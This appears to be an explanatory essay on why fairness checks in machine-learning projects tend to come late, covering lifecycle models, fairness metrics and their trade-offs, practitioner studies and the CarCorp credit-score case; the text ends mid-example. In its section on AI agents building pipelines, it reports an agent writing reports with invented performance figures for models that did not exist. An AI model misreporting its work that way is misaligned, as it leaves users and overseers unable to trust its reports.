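# Ethics across the machine-learning project lifecycle: why the timing of fairness work matters

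## The stages of a machine-learning project and what a fairness check measures

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program derives a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The resulting model takes in facts about a new case and returns a prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. Banks, hospitals, tax offices and city governments use such predictions to decide whom to lend to, treat or investigate. If a model makes more mistakes about one group than another, people in that group are more likely to be wrongly refused loans, miss treatment they need or be inspected without good reason.

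Algorithmic fairness is the field that studies such differences. Its best-known tools are fairness metrics, numbers that compare a model's results between groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, trace close relatives of today's metrics to educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s. A team can compute a fairness metric with only a finished model and some test cases whose outcomes and group membership are known, so it is tempting to leave fairness until the end. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, observed that fairness work in practice often amounts to enforcing a somewhat arbitrary metric on a system that is already built or in use.

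By that point people have made a long series of decisions. A project's lifecycle runs from problem formulation (turning a general goal into a specific prediction task) through data collection, model building, evaluation and deployment to monitoring and retirement. Companies have used such schemes for 25 years. The most widely adopted is CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining. Chapman, Clinton and colleagues set it out in *CRISP-DM 1.0* (2000) for a consortium of technology, car and insurance companies. It has six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. Teams may move back and forth between them. *DF-DM* (2024) still treats CRISP-DM as the industry standard.

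CRISP-DM lets a team reconsider its work in the evaluation phase, which, according to *The 4+1 Model of Data Science* (2023), includes a check for any important business issue that the team has not considered enough. But business issues are the client's concerns, and the people whom the model will sort are not the client. The opening phase also works "from a business perspective", a phrase that Passi and Barocas (2019) quote from the CRISP-DM guide in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. They call that phase perhaps the most crucial in a project because it is where the team turns a vague goal into a question it can answer with data.

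### One model from start to finish

Suppose a city that pays income support receives more applications than its staff can examine closely, and the head of the department wants a model that flags the ones worth investigating.

A goal like "fewer wrong payments" is too vague to train a model on, so somebody has to name a target variable, the quantity or category that the model will learn to predict. The target could be deliberate fraud, any error in the application, an error above a certain sum, or a caseworker's opinion that the file needed a closer look. These targets pick out different people. A cleaner who misreports her hours because her shifts change every week would count under "any error" but not under "fraud". The department could also look for applicants who receive less than they are legally entitled to.

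Next the model needs labels, the recorded values of the target for past cases, and the department has them only for files that somebody once investigated. The decision to use those files therefore determines whose suspicions the model will learn. The old verdicts are also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the department wants to know, since a caseworker's verdict may not match the truth about an application. The applicants gave their details to get support, not to train a model, so the city must also decide whether to ask for their consent, tell them or do neither.

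During model building, the data scientists choose which facts about an applicant the model may use. If they leave out nationality, the model may still infer it, because, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain, many facts that are each weakly related to a group can together reveal who belongs to it. The team also decides how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case, and that ratio determines the score needed to trigger a flag. During evaluation, the team chooses the test files, the groups to compare and the measure to compare them by. The final check, a fairness test on the finished model, is part of this stage.

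The way a model is deployed determines what happens to the people it flags. *Aequitas*, the 2018 paper by Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues on their open-source audit toolkit, distinguishes assistive interventions from punitive ones. The same score could be used to send either an adviser who helps to correct the form or an inspector. In its work on Rotterdam's risk-scoring system, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports described investigators who reportedly sift through laundry and count toothbrushes, and recipients who lost benefits or faced large repayment demands over small errors.

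Somebody has to keep checking the model after launch, because its accuracy or fairness can slip as applicants and the rules for support change, which engineers call drift. Saleiro and colleagues want policymakers, as well as the builders, to repeat the audit periodically. New labels will come mostly from files the model flagged, so its mistakes can shape the data later used to evaluate it (a feedback loop). CRISP-DM's six phases leave out retirement, which raises questions that are easier to answer before launch: who may switch the model off, on what evidence, and what the city owes the people it investigated needlessly.

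### Where harm gets in

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) argues that "the data is biased", the usual explanation when a model treats groups differently, is too blunt to be useful. It illustrates this with two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher builds a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women. She suspects that her data contain too few women who had heart attacks, adds more such cases, and the model improves. Her co-worker builds a model to rate job applicants, trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it rates few women as suitable. He also adds more women to the data, but this doesn't help because the new examples carry the same biased human ratings.

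Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm, and the two colleagues met two of them. The researcher's sample had representation bias because it included too few cases from one part of the population. Suresh and Guttag give ImageNet, a large image collection, as a real example. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States and only 1% from China, and models trained on it do worse on pictures from countries it under-samples. The co-worker's data had measurement bias, which arises when a feature or label is a poor proxy, or when people generate it differently for different groups. If a factory watches one site more closely than the others, it will record more mistakes there even if the work is no worse. The benefits office has the same problem if its investigators used to single out certain neighbourhoods.

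Historical bias is harder to see because the data is accurate. Suppose the income rules are harder to follow for people with irregular shifts. Then these people make more errors, the records correctly show this, and the model will direct inspectors to people in insecure jobs. More data of the same kind would not help either.

Aggregation bias comes from fitting one rule to groups for whom the same fact means different things. For example, frequent changes of address might point to a false claim among settled tenants but only reflect the rental market among students. Learning bias comes from choices made in training. Compressing a model, for instance, can reduce its accuracy on rare kinds of cases first, because a model with limited capacity keeps the frequent patterns.

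Evaluation bias comes from how a model is tested. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face-analysis benchmarks, so a product could do badly on these women and still earn a good overall score. Deployment bias occurs when people use a model for a different problem from the one it was built for. For example, courts have used tools designed to predict reoffending to help decide the length of sentences.

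A team can use the scheme to identify which repair might work. Suresh and Guttag don't offer a checklist, because it would suggest a complete set of solutions, and they acknowledge that several sources can operate at once. Their account starts with data collection, which leaves a gap that matters for timing. It covers the choice of what to predict only under measurement bias, as a question about labels, and has no stage for the earlier choice of whether to predict anything. Black and colleagues place both choices before data collection, the decision whether to predict under viability assessment and the decision what to predict under problem formulation. They surveyed the fairness literature and found that researchers had neglected both stages in favour of statistical modelling.

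### Four ways to count mistakes

A fairness metric starts from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts cases by what the model predicted and what turned out to be true. In the benefits model's matrix, true positives are flagged applications that warranted investigation, and false positives are flagged applications that did not. False negatives are unflagged applications that warranted investigation, and true negatives are unflagged applications that did not.

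Lighthouse Reports, in its published methodology on a welfare model in Amsterdam, computes four metrics from these cells:

- **Selection rate**: everyone flagged, divided by everyone in the group.
- **False positive rate**: false positives divided by everyone who did not warrant investigation. This is the risk that an applicant with a clean file runs.
- **False discovery rate**: false positives divided by everyone flagged, or how often a flag is wrong.
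- **False positive share**: false positives divided by everyone in the group.

Whether a model passes a fairness check depends on the denominators used. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. The share of applications that warrant investigation, called the base rate, is 30% in group A (300 applications) and 10% in group B (100). In each group, the model flags 60% of the applications that warrant investigation, and 60% of its flags are correct.

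| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Warrant investigation | 300 | 100 |
| True positives | 180 | 60 |
| False positives | 120 | 40 |
| False negatives | 120 | 40 |
| True negatives | 580 | 860 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 120/700 = 17.1% | 40/900 = 4.4% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive share | 12% | 4% |

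Two auditors can calculate correctly and still disagree about whether this model is fair. One who compares false discovery rates will pass it, because a flag is equally likely to be wrong in either group. But one who compares false positive rates will fail it, because an applicant in group A with nothing wrong in the file is almost four times as likely to be investigated as one in group B.

### Why the four cannot all be equal

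It is natural to hope that a better model would satisfy both auditors. In general it cannot, and the reason is short. Write *p* for a group's base rate. False positives all come from the remaining part of the group, 1 − *p*, and so

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − *p*).

If two groups have different base rates but the same nonzero false positive rate, their false positive shares must differ. So when base rates differ, no model that wrongly flags even one person can have equal values for both groups on all four metrics, regardless of the quality of the data.

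The better-known version of the result brings in the cases a model misses. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that ties the quantities together:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right, and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of warranted cases that the model finds. In the example both are 0.6 in both groups, so the last two factors multiply to 0.4 in each. Only the first factor differs. It is 300/700 for group A and 100/900 for group B, and multiplying by 0.4 gives the false positive rates of 17.1% and 4.4% in the table. If base rates differ, and the model finds some warranted cases but also raises some false alarms, then PPV, TPR and the false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups, although two of them can be. *Fairness Metrics*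 (2020) notes that a team may equalise PPV and TPR under unequal base rates, but the false positive rates will then be unequal, as they are in the table.

Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to rate defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. The recorded reoffending rates in the data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and with a gap like that both findings could be true.

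The same conflict affects the many tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three fairness conditions. Scores should be accurate as probabilities within each group, so that about 70% of the people given a 70% score turn out positive. The average score should also be equal across groups among people who turn out positive, and equal across groups among those who turn out negative. The paper proves that all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires the data to be close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies whether human judges or software assign the scores.

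Requiring equal selection rates is stricter still. Even a perfect model would flag 30% of group A and 10% of group B. *Group Fairness Metrics* notes that perfect prediction rules out equal selection rates whenever base rates differ. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses the technical literature's names for these ideas: independence for equal selection rates, separation for equal error rates, and sufficiency for predictions that mean the same in every group.

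Fairness is still possible, and the choice of metric matters. In the example, the city could equalise the false positive rates in two ways while the model still finds 60% of warranted cases. It could make the model worse for group B until it wrongly flagged 17.1% of clean files there too. About 154 people in group B would then be investigated for nothing instead of 40, and nobody in group A would be better off. Or the city could find better information about group A and lower the rate there to 4.4%, which would spare about 89 people. The second option is clearly better, yet it creates a new gap in the false discovery rate, which would be 15% for group A and 40% for group B. A gap between groups does not show who has been helped or hurt, so somebody still has to judge which errors matter most in each case, as Amsterdam did when it chose the false positive share.

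### What a final check takes for granted

A team that runs a fairness check at the end of a project has already accepted the task, the labels, the groups being compared and the intended use. Any of these can be wrong even when the results of the check look fine.

Labels are the clearest case. Suppose that 300 applications in group B also warranted investigation, but past investigators recorded only 100 of them because they seldom looked at that group. The table above would not change, because its "true" outcomes are the recorded ones. The difference in base rates that causes the conflict could therefore come from past investigators' suspicions. Abràmoff, Tarver and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Considerations for addressing bias in artificial intelligence for health equity* that one common way of analysing bias in medical AI wrongly assumes that the reference standard is perfectly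 correct.

A poor choice of task does similar damage. If the target is "a caseworker found this file suspicious", equal error rates mean that the model reproduces caseworkers' suspicions equally well for every group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write that meeting a fairness criterion does no good if the target is inadequate, and that if people cannot agree on an adequate target, it may be right to suspend machine learning for that purpose.

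Separate checks by sex and by nationality may both show no disparity even while foreign single mothers fare badly. The metrics also count flags without measuring what happens to people after they are flagged. Saleiro and colleagues advise watching false positives where an intervention could hurt people and false negatives where it mostly helps them, but a team can't do this until it knows what the department intends to do with the flags. If the department decides after the check to make home visits instead of sending letters, the city can learn little about the harm from the old result.

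Better metrics would fix some of these problems, but they would not answer ethical questions that don't involve comparing groups. One such question is whether to build the system at all. The Fairlearn software guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, warns of a "solutionism trap", the assumption that the best solution to a problem involves technology. A shorter application form, for example, might prevent more wrong payments than any model. Another question is consent. If it is wrong to search someone's home based on a score, it is still wrong when the score's error rates are equal across groups.

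A confusion matrix also doesn't record whether people can effectively appeal a decision. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examined the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, in which the tax authorities used a risk classification model and accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Parents who asked which of their details were wrong, or what evidence was missing, often got no answer. Chouldechova, whose equation did much to define the technical debate, called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

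The argument for spreading ethics work over the whole lifecycle rests on three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. The first is that teams look for ethical problems late, which interviews can help to establish. The second is that early choices matter more than late fixes, which would be false if adjusting a finished model removed as much harm as changing what it predicts. The third is that deployment makes correction harder, because by then the model may be shaping its own data and other people have built their routines around it. None of these claims implies that a good start is enough. Abràmoff and colleagues hold that even when a team has dealt with all the bias in the earlier phases, the next phase can introduce more.

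## Why development teams check fairness late

Evidence on whether teams leave fairness late comes from interviews and surveys, in which people report only what they remember and are willing to admit. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) carried out the first systematic study of commercial teams. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 people across the industry. The interviewees, who built image captioners, chatbots, search engines and tutoring software, often learned of serious fairness problems from customer complaints or the press. One engineer said that you release the model and "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% rated it at least "very" accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after deployment,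 despite running user studies.

The study's recruitment method may exaggerate this. Holstein and colleagues looked for news stories about biased products and contacted members of the teams behind them. Such teams have usually had a problem that came out after launch. The researchers acknowledge that this method probably also favoured people who cared about fairness more than most. Even so, only 21% of survey respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all".

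Some teams did start earlier. Among the 65% of respondents whose teams had some control over data collection, 58% said they considered fairness at that stage, or nearly two in five of everyone surveyed. But the main interviews went through each project stage by stage, starting with data collection, so they offer little evidence about whether anyone raised fairness while the team was choosing what to predict.

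For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied the organisations around product teams by interviewing 26 people whose work included fairness or "responsible AI" projects. The most common obstacles were a lack of accountability, incentives that favoured other work, and decision-makers who reacted only to outside pressure. The last of these is enough by itself to delay action until after a product's release, because outsiders can seldom examine the product before then. Some organisations had begun to assess problems proactively, but this was not yet widespread. The interviewees did this work themselves, so they saw the obstacles closely but may also have been inclined to think that their employers undervalued it.

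Checklists were one proposed aid. Michael Madaio and co-authors designed some in 2020 to study organisational obstacles to fairness, and in 2022 they examined how practitioners assess fairness and what support they need. But teams still need time and knowledge to work through a checklist. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) reviews earlier research on industry and reports that practitioners often felt unprepared for fairness tools and checklists, or even overwhelmed by them.

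### The newest interviews

All of that is several years old, but the order of priorities seems not to have changed much. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, covering projects in 23 countries and in fields such as finance, health care and telecommunications. Their recruitment messages left out the word "fairness" to avoid attracting enthusiasts. Sixteen of the practitioners said fairness played no part when their teams weighed performance, usability and deadlines against each other. Six treated it as negotiable, and four put it first, in some cases extending a deadline to do so. Eleven used no technique to promote fairness beyond looking at the data.

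Few of them measured fairness either. The paper's tables give different splits, but at most three participants used explicit fairness metrics. The others had no real evaluation or relied on ordinary performance scores such as accuracy. When asked for an example of a fairness concern, one researcher replied that a model with more than 80% accuracy is fair. But a model can exceed that threshold and still perform badly for a minority. If it is correct for 95% of people in a group that makes up 90% of the population, but for only half of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 90.5%.

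The sample has limits. Most participants worked in teams of 4 to 12 people, several held research posts, and most had answered an open call on LinkedIn. It includes no large companies with dedicated responsible-AI staff. But people tend to overstate their virtues to an interviewer, so the true figures for teams like these could be worse.

Boufaied and colleagues also asked participants directly about fairness concerns in the early stages of a project. The answers fell into three groups: imbalanced or badly labelled data (eight participants), data that misrepresented a population (four) and gaps in coverage (one). All of these are problems with data the team had already decided to use, and none of the answers expressed doubt about the target variable.

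The interviews support the claim that many teams measure fairness late or never, but not the broader claim that teams think about it last, since quite a few worry about their data earlier. Interviewees said little about the choice of task, which could mean that nobody discussed it or that nobody thought of the discussion as being about fairness. An interviewer can't easily tell which. Finding out requires someone to observe the discussions, as Passi and Barocas did for a car-finance project.

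### What people write about

Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) studied fairness in writing published outside academic journals. For *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, they selected 65 blog posts, reports and technical articles from 400 search results and took 686 short extracts from them. Of these, 202 concerned how teams manage fairness during a project. The largest category, with 55 extracts, was model training and related techniques for reducing bias. Monitoring and evaluation had 31, data practices 30, requirements and policy 14, and testing 9. They conclude that attention is concentrated during or after model development.

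This count measures how much is written about fairness work, which may differ from how much work is done. A company may write at length about a debiasing technique because it makes a good blog post, while a meeting that rejected a bad idea leaves nothing to publish. The search also covered only the top 100 results for each of four queries. Still, someone who looks online for advice on handling fairness will mostly find advice about models that already exist or soon will.

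Academic research shows the same tendency. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) sorted 95 research papers by the stage of the machine-learning lifecycle they address, with some papers able to count under several stages.

| Stage | Papers (of 95) |
| --- | --- |
| Problem definition | 6 |
| Data collection and preparation | 25 |
| Model development | 31 |
| Model evaluation | 28 |
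| Monitoring and retraining | 34 |

Only three of the six deal with problem definition alone, and two appear under every stage in the table.

Much of the research classed as monitoring seems to be about the final check rather than live systems. Nepomuceno and Petrillo also sorted the 95 papers by the stages of ordinary software development, and 30 of the 34 monitoring papers fall under testing. Only nine of the 95 count as maintenance.

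The mapping covers research papers and doesn't measure what companies do. In 82 of the 95 papers, every author worked at a university or research centre. The search required the words "software" and "fairness", so it could miss work that legal scholars or sociologists describe in other terms. The mapping does show what a practitioner can borrow, and it suggests why researchers neglect the early stages. Of the 95 papers, 48 used the same census dataset on income, 37 used one on German credit, and 30 used the COMPAS data on reoffending. Somebody else has already chosen the target in a ready-made dataset, and a researcher who wants to compare a new method with older ones has good reason to keep that target.

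### How the check slides to the end

One cause is mathematical. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) write the three main families of group metrics in symbols in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*. In this notation, *A* is a person's group, *Y* is the recorded outcome and *Ŷ* is the model's prediction. ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar (|) means "among people with the same value of".

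- **Independence** (equal selection rates): *Ŷ* ⊥ *A*
- **Separation** (equal error rates): *Ŷ* ⊥ *A* | *Y*
- **Sufficiency** (a prediction means the same in every group): *Y* ⊥ *A* | *Ŷ*

All three metrics use the model's predictions, *Ŷ*, which don't exist until someone has trained a model. A team that equates fairness with these metrics has nothing to compute for the first half of the project.

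But *Y* and *A* are in the data before training starts, so a team can compare the recorded outcomes of different groups straight away. If the base rates differ, as in the benefits example, the team already knows it will have to choose between metrics, and it can debate which to use before it writes any training code.

*A* may be missing, however. Holstein and colleagues found that many teams could get demographic information only for whole regions or organisations, if at all. School policies and federal privacy law typically bar companies that make software for American schools from collecting it for individual pupils. Teams that tried to use the coarser figures soon gave up for lack of time. One interviewee pointed out that a school's demographics may mislead anyway, because only its gifted or remedial pupils might use the product. A team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess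 applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided against using it. The tool was buggy, and interviewees worried more generally that such guesses introduce their own biases, so any tool that makes them would also have to be checked for bias.

Missing data delays fairness checks because a team that doesn't know which groups people belong to can't find a performance gap between those groups, even in a finished model. Customers who complain after launch often supply this information, for example by saying that the product doesn't understand people with their accent or doesn't recognise faces like theirs.

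Fairness work is also often not clearly anyone's job. Most of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees said their organisations did not generally reward it, and they often did it on their own time. An engineer on an essay-scoring system wanted better communication between the people who decide what data to collect and the people who build models from it. In Boufaied and colleagues' interviews, only four of the 26 participants described managers or other leaders as taking part in interpreting fairness requirements, and ten said their organisations had no official documentation of them. These gaps matter most at the start of a project, because managers and clients usually set its goal. An engineer who joins later can reweight the training examples, giving some more influence than others, but may have no authority to say that the company is predicting the wrong thing.

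Deadlines and accuracy targets also push fairness work back. A client can check whether the software arrived on time and how accurate it is. If the contract sets no fairness target, a team under pressure can drop fairness without breaking any promise. One participant in Boufaied and colleagues' study called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another said there had been no trade-off to make, since nobody had set a fairness requirement. One data science manager's team had fairness prompts in its planning templates, and standard documents that broke down results by gender, age and region. The manager still said the team would deprioritise fairness unless somebody framed it as a product requirement, so these practices evidently don't protect fairness work when features compete for the team's time.

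### Tools that begin in the middle

Software toolkits have made fairness checks much easier to run, but they reinforce the habit of checking late. Nguyen and colleagues note that three well-known toolkits, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, concentrate on model development and do little to help a team work out its requirements. The methods that Das and colleagues catalogue all need a dataset with a target column or a model that already makes predictions, which explains this focus. Some alter the training data, for example by reweighting it or changing labels, while others add constraints during training or adjust the predictions afterwards. No function can take a vague business goal and return a warning that "spending" is a bad stand-in for "illness". Fairlearn's guide does discuss whether technology is the right answer at all, but the code runs whether or not the user reads the guide.

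Das and colleagues looked at how people use 13 such libraries in 204 public software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Many of the projects were exercises by people learning the subject, so this isn't a survey of commercial products. The study also analysed 4,212 posts in which users and developers of the libraries discussed problems. Besides bugs and installation trouble, people struggled to work out what fairness meant in their setting, and they asked which method to follow. Most of the discussions concerned requirements, deployment or maintenance, which fall at the start and end of the lifecycle, although the libraries were built for the middle.

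Practitioners may also turn to the tools only after a fairness problem has appeared. For a 2022 study, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, researchers recruited practitioners who had met fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit, and 41 responded. The researchers watched participants explore two toolkits and then write code with one of them to assess and reduce unfairness in a task the researchers had set. This is a sensible way to test a toolkit, but the study, like the toolkits, starts from a task that has already been chosen.

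### The case for waiting

Some of this delay is reasonable. Teams build prototypes to find out whether an idea works, and they abandon many of them because the data is too thin or the predictions are too weak to be useful. A full fairness audit of a model that nobody will use is wasted effort. It may even do some harm if it means asking people for their ethnicity or disability status to test a product that is never released. Waiting must save some work, but it is hard to say how much because none of the studies above counted abandoned prototypes.

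There is also good evidence that harms are hard to foresee. A product manager for a search engine told Holstein and colleagues that the team had found many strange biases by accident, which nobody would have expected. Some teams met to imagine everything that could go wrong, but they were limited by their own knowledge, since no single person understands every kind of bias in every culture. The groups to consider also depend on the product. For software that grades writing, the important division might be between native and non-native speakers, which a team that thinks only of race and sex would miss. User studies help only to a limited extent. For example, one chatbot researcher could get only 8 or 10 participants at a time.

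Sometimes a team knows about a fairness problem but lacks the knowledge to fix it. Customers complained that an image captioner recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified those from others. The obvious remedy was to add more pictures, but nobody on the team knew what the missing celebrities looked like, so they couldn't tell which pictures were right. Meeting about fairness at the start of the project would probably not have helped much.

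This is a strong defence of measuring fairness late, but it gives teams much less reason to put off thinking about it. The engineer on the essay-scoring system did not need a trained model to know that the system would require examples of African American students with high scores, and that the collected data contained very few. A team can also ask, before training a model, whether past investigators' verdicts are a fair record of who broke the rules, or what will happen to the people a model flags. These questions take a few hours to discuss, so a team can ask them about every prototype without wasting much time.

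Another weakness of the argument from abandoned prototypes is that waiting to check fairness changes which problems people are willing to mention, as well as when they find them. The prototypes that survive have met an accuracy target, and by then a client may have seen a demonstration and somebody may have promised a delivery date. A person who says at that point that the target variable is wrong is asking colleagues to throw away work that has just succeeded. A gap in error rates is easier to raise because the team can try to fix it without starting again.

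### When an AI agent builds the pipeline

AI agents now also write much of the code, and some build whole machine-learning pipelines. The user supplies raw data and a plain-language description, and the agent writes a program, runs it, checks the score and tries again. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) tested what happens when the user asks such an agent for a fair result.

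The task was to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones equally well on light and dark skin. The agents trained their models on more than 17,000 images labeled with skin tone. Richter and colleagues then tested the models on 656 different images, balanced between light and dark skin. They measured quality by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They measured unfairness as the difference in AUC between the best- and worst-scoring skin-tone groups.

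Two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, each received four increasingly specific instructions. In the first, an imaginary dermatologist asked only for a classifier. The second added a request for fairness across skin tones, the third stated that the AUC gap should be minimal without compromising overall performance, and the fourth also suggested methods. Each agent attempted each instruction seven times, for a total of 28 attempts per agent.

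| Instruction | What AIDE's pipelines did | What MLZero's pipelines did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task only | Ignored the skin-tone column | About half used skin tone as an input; none tried to improve fairness |
| Plus "be fair" | Ignored the skin-tone column | Used skin tone as an input and reweighted the diagnoses, regardless of skin tone |
| Plus the AUC gap | 3 of 7 measured fairness correctly and tried to improve it | Much the same as above; two also reported AUC for each group |
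| Plus suggested methods | All 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | 2 of 7 reweighted by skin-tone group |

The baselines were a panel of three dermatologists, who classified the test images by eye, and three versions of a pipeline written by human experts and trained on the same collection, two of them after extra cleaning. During training, the expert pipelines used both overall AUC and the fairness gap to choose which version of the model to keep. Every agent-built pipeline scored at least 10 points below the dermatologists on AUC. The agents' results also varied far more from run to run than the experts' did, and all the agent-built pipelines had much larger fairness gaps than the expert version trained on data without duplicate and noisy images.

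The more detailed instructions changed the code but did not make the models fairer. Richter and colleagues examined the pipelines that reweighted by skin tone and found that performance on images of the darkest skin was often close to guessing. Giving those images more weight could not fix a model that had learned almost nothing useful from them.

The scores are a poor guide to what agents can do today. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and smaller OpenAI models from 2025, which are far weaker than current models, and each agent had only 20 steps to search. A current agent might well build a better classifier and understand "be fair" without further help.

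The way the agents search is a more lasting concern because it repeats the habits of hurried human teams. An agent of this type keeps the candidate pipeline with the best predictive performance on held-out data, so it favors accuracy unless somebody changes the objective. The usual benchmark, OpenAI's MLE-bench, takes 75 tasks from online competitions that typically rank entries by a single score. Its melanoma task has no skin-tone labels, so nobody can use it to check whether a model works equally well on dark skin. AIDE did not account for skin tone until the instruction named a metric, much as Boufaied and colleagues' participants dropped fairness when no client had asked for it. Whether a project addresses fairness therefore depends on the written brief, and its author may be a doctor who has never heard of an AUC gap.

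A late check is also less reliable if the agent performs it. Because of a fault in AIDE, some runs finished without a working pipeline, but the agent still wrote reports with invented performance figures. Richter and colleagues found this by inspecting the runs, and they had to repair the software before continuing. A user who received only the report would have had a fairness result for a model that did not exist. Someone other than the agent has to run the final test, on data the agent has not seen.

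Agents could also remove one long-standing reason that teams check fairness late. If building a rough model takes an afternoon instead of a month, a team doesn't have to wait until the end of a project to examine predictions. It could have an agent train a quick model for each candidate target and compare whom each model selects, before the team makes any promises to a client. Richter and colleagues did not try this because they had fixed the target themselves, and an agent that receives a target in its instructions has little reason to question it.

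## A car-finance project: how a business goal becomes a prediction task

Interviews leave open whether teams argue about the ethics of what they predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* gets closer to an answer because one of the researchers, Samir Passi, was on the team. He worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company from June to November 2017, with the company's agreement to the research. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

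The project concerned a subsidiary, which the researchers call CarCorp, that collects the details of people who want to finance a car but have a short credit history or a poor credit score, usually between 300 and 600 on a scale that runs to 850. Each set of details is a "lead", and car dealers pay for leads. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve lead quality so that dealers would keep buying. Because the dealers were the customers, quality meant quality for them, and the people looking for loans had no say in it.

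### From lead quality to a score of 500

Some people at CarCorp judged a lead's quality by the applicant's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Everyone on the business side agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they settled on defining quality as "financeability", or whether the dealer could finance the applicant. Dealers approve loans by different rules, so one dealer may finance an applicant whom another turns away. The teams therefore framed the task as matching, which meant predicting which dealer was most likely to finance each applicant and sending the lead there.

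A model can learn whom dealers will approve only from their past decisions. CarCorp processed close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, and they had little reason to. The data scientists said matching was impossible without more of this data and told the business team to start collecting it. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something already in the database that could stand in for a dealer's decision.

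Credit scores were an obvious candidate because dealers rely on them heavily. But American law bars CarCorp from getting an exact score from a credit bureau without the applicant's explicit consent, and applicants have no reason to consent for a company that doesn't make loans. CarCorp had only approximate ranges, reported by applicants or supplied by other agencies, and only for about 10% of its leads. Where available, these ranges improved predictions of who would get a loan. The business team wondered whether machine learning could predict the range for the other 90%.

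The ranges also overlapped. One supplier might put a score of 490 in a band from 476 to 525, and another in a band from 451 to 500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested using a single threshold of 500 instead. Market analysis and some word of mouth indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved an applicant's chance of approval. Most bands fell wholly on one side of the threshold, so their exact edges no longer mattered. The task was now to predict whether a person's score was above 500. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, in which the score stood in for a dealer's decision, the decision for financeability, and financeability for quality.

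The threshold of 500 fell in the middle of the 476–525 band, which held many leads, and the models did little better than a coin flip at telling which of them were above it. Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, describe what is evidently the same project under other pseudonyms and report that the data scientist later reached 76% accuracy by deleting every lead in that band. This figure was the PPV described in the first section (of the people the model placed above 500, the share who belonged there), and it came from data that left out the people nearest the cut-off, where a mistake matters most.

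Even a sound figure would have measured only the last step, predicting whether an applicant scores above 500. Suppose dealers finance 80% of applicants above 500 and 30% of those below. Then 0.76 × 80% + 0.24 × 30%, or 68%, of the people the model selects would get a loan. If dealers approved only 60% of the above-500 applicants from one neighbourhood, about 53% of the people selected there would get one. A fairness check on the score predictions would show no gap between that neighbourhood and the others.

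The team tried free tax data by postal area, which didn't help. The credit bureau Experian sold better data, but the team couldn't tell whether it would help without buying it, and decided not to. The project stopped two months later. The data scientist blamed the data, but a business analyst thought the problem itself was hard, because almost everyone in the database had poor credit, and people get poor credit for thousands of reasons that the data doesn't record, such as a divorce or a gambling problem. By then the analyst was explaining why it is hard to tell whose credit score is above or below 500, and no longer mentioned the original question of what makes a lead good.

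### One applicant under two tasks

A hypothetical applicant has a score of 480. A divorce damaged her credit, but she now has a steady job, and three dealers in CarCorp's network have often financed people like her.

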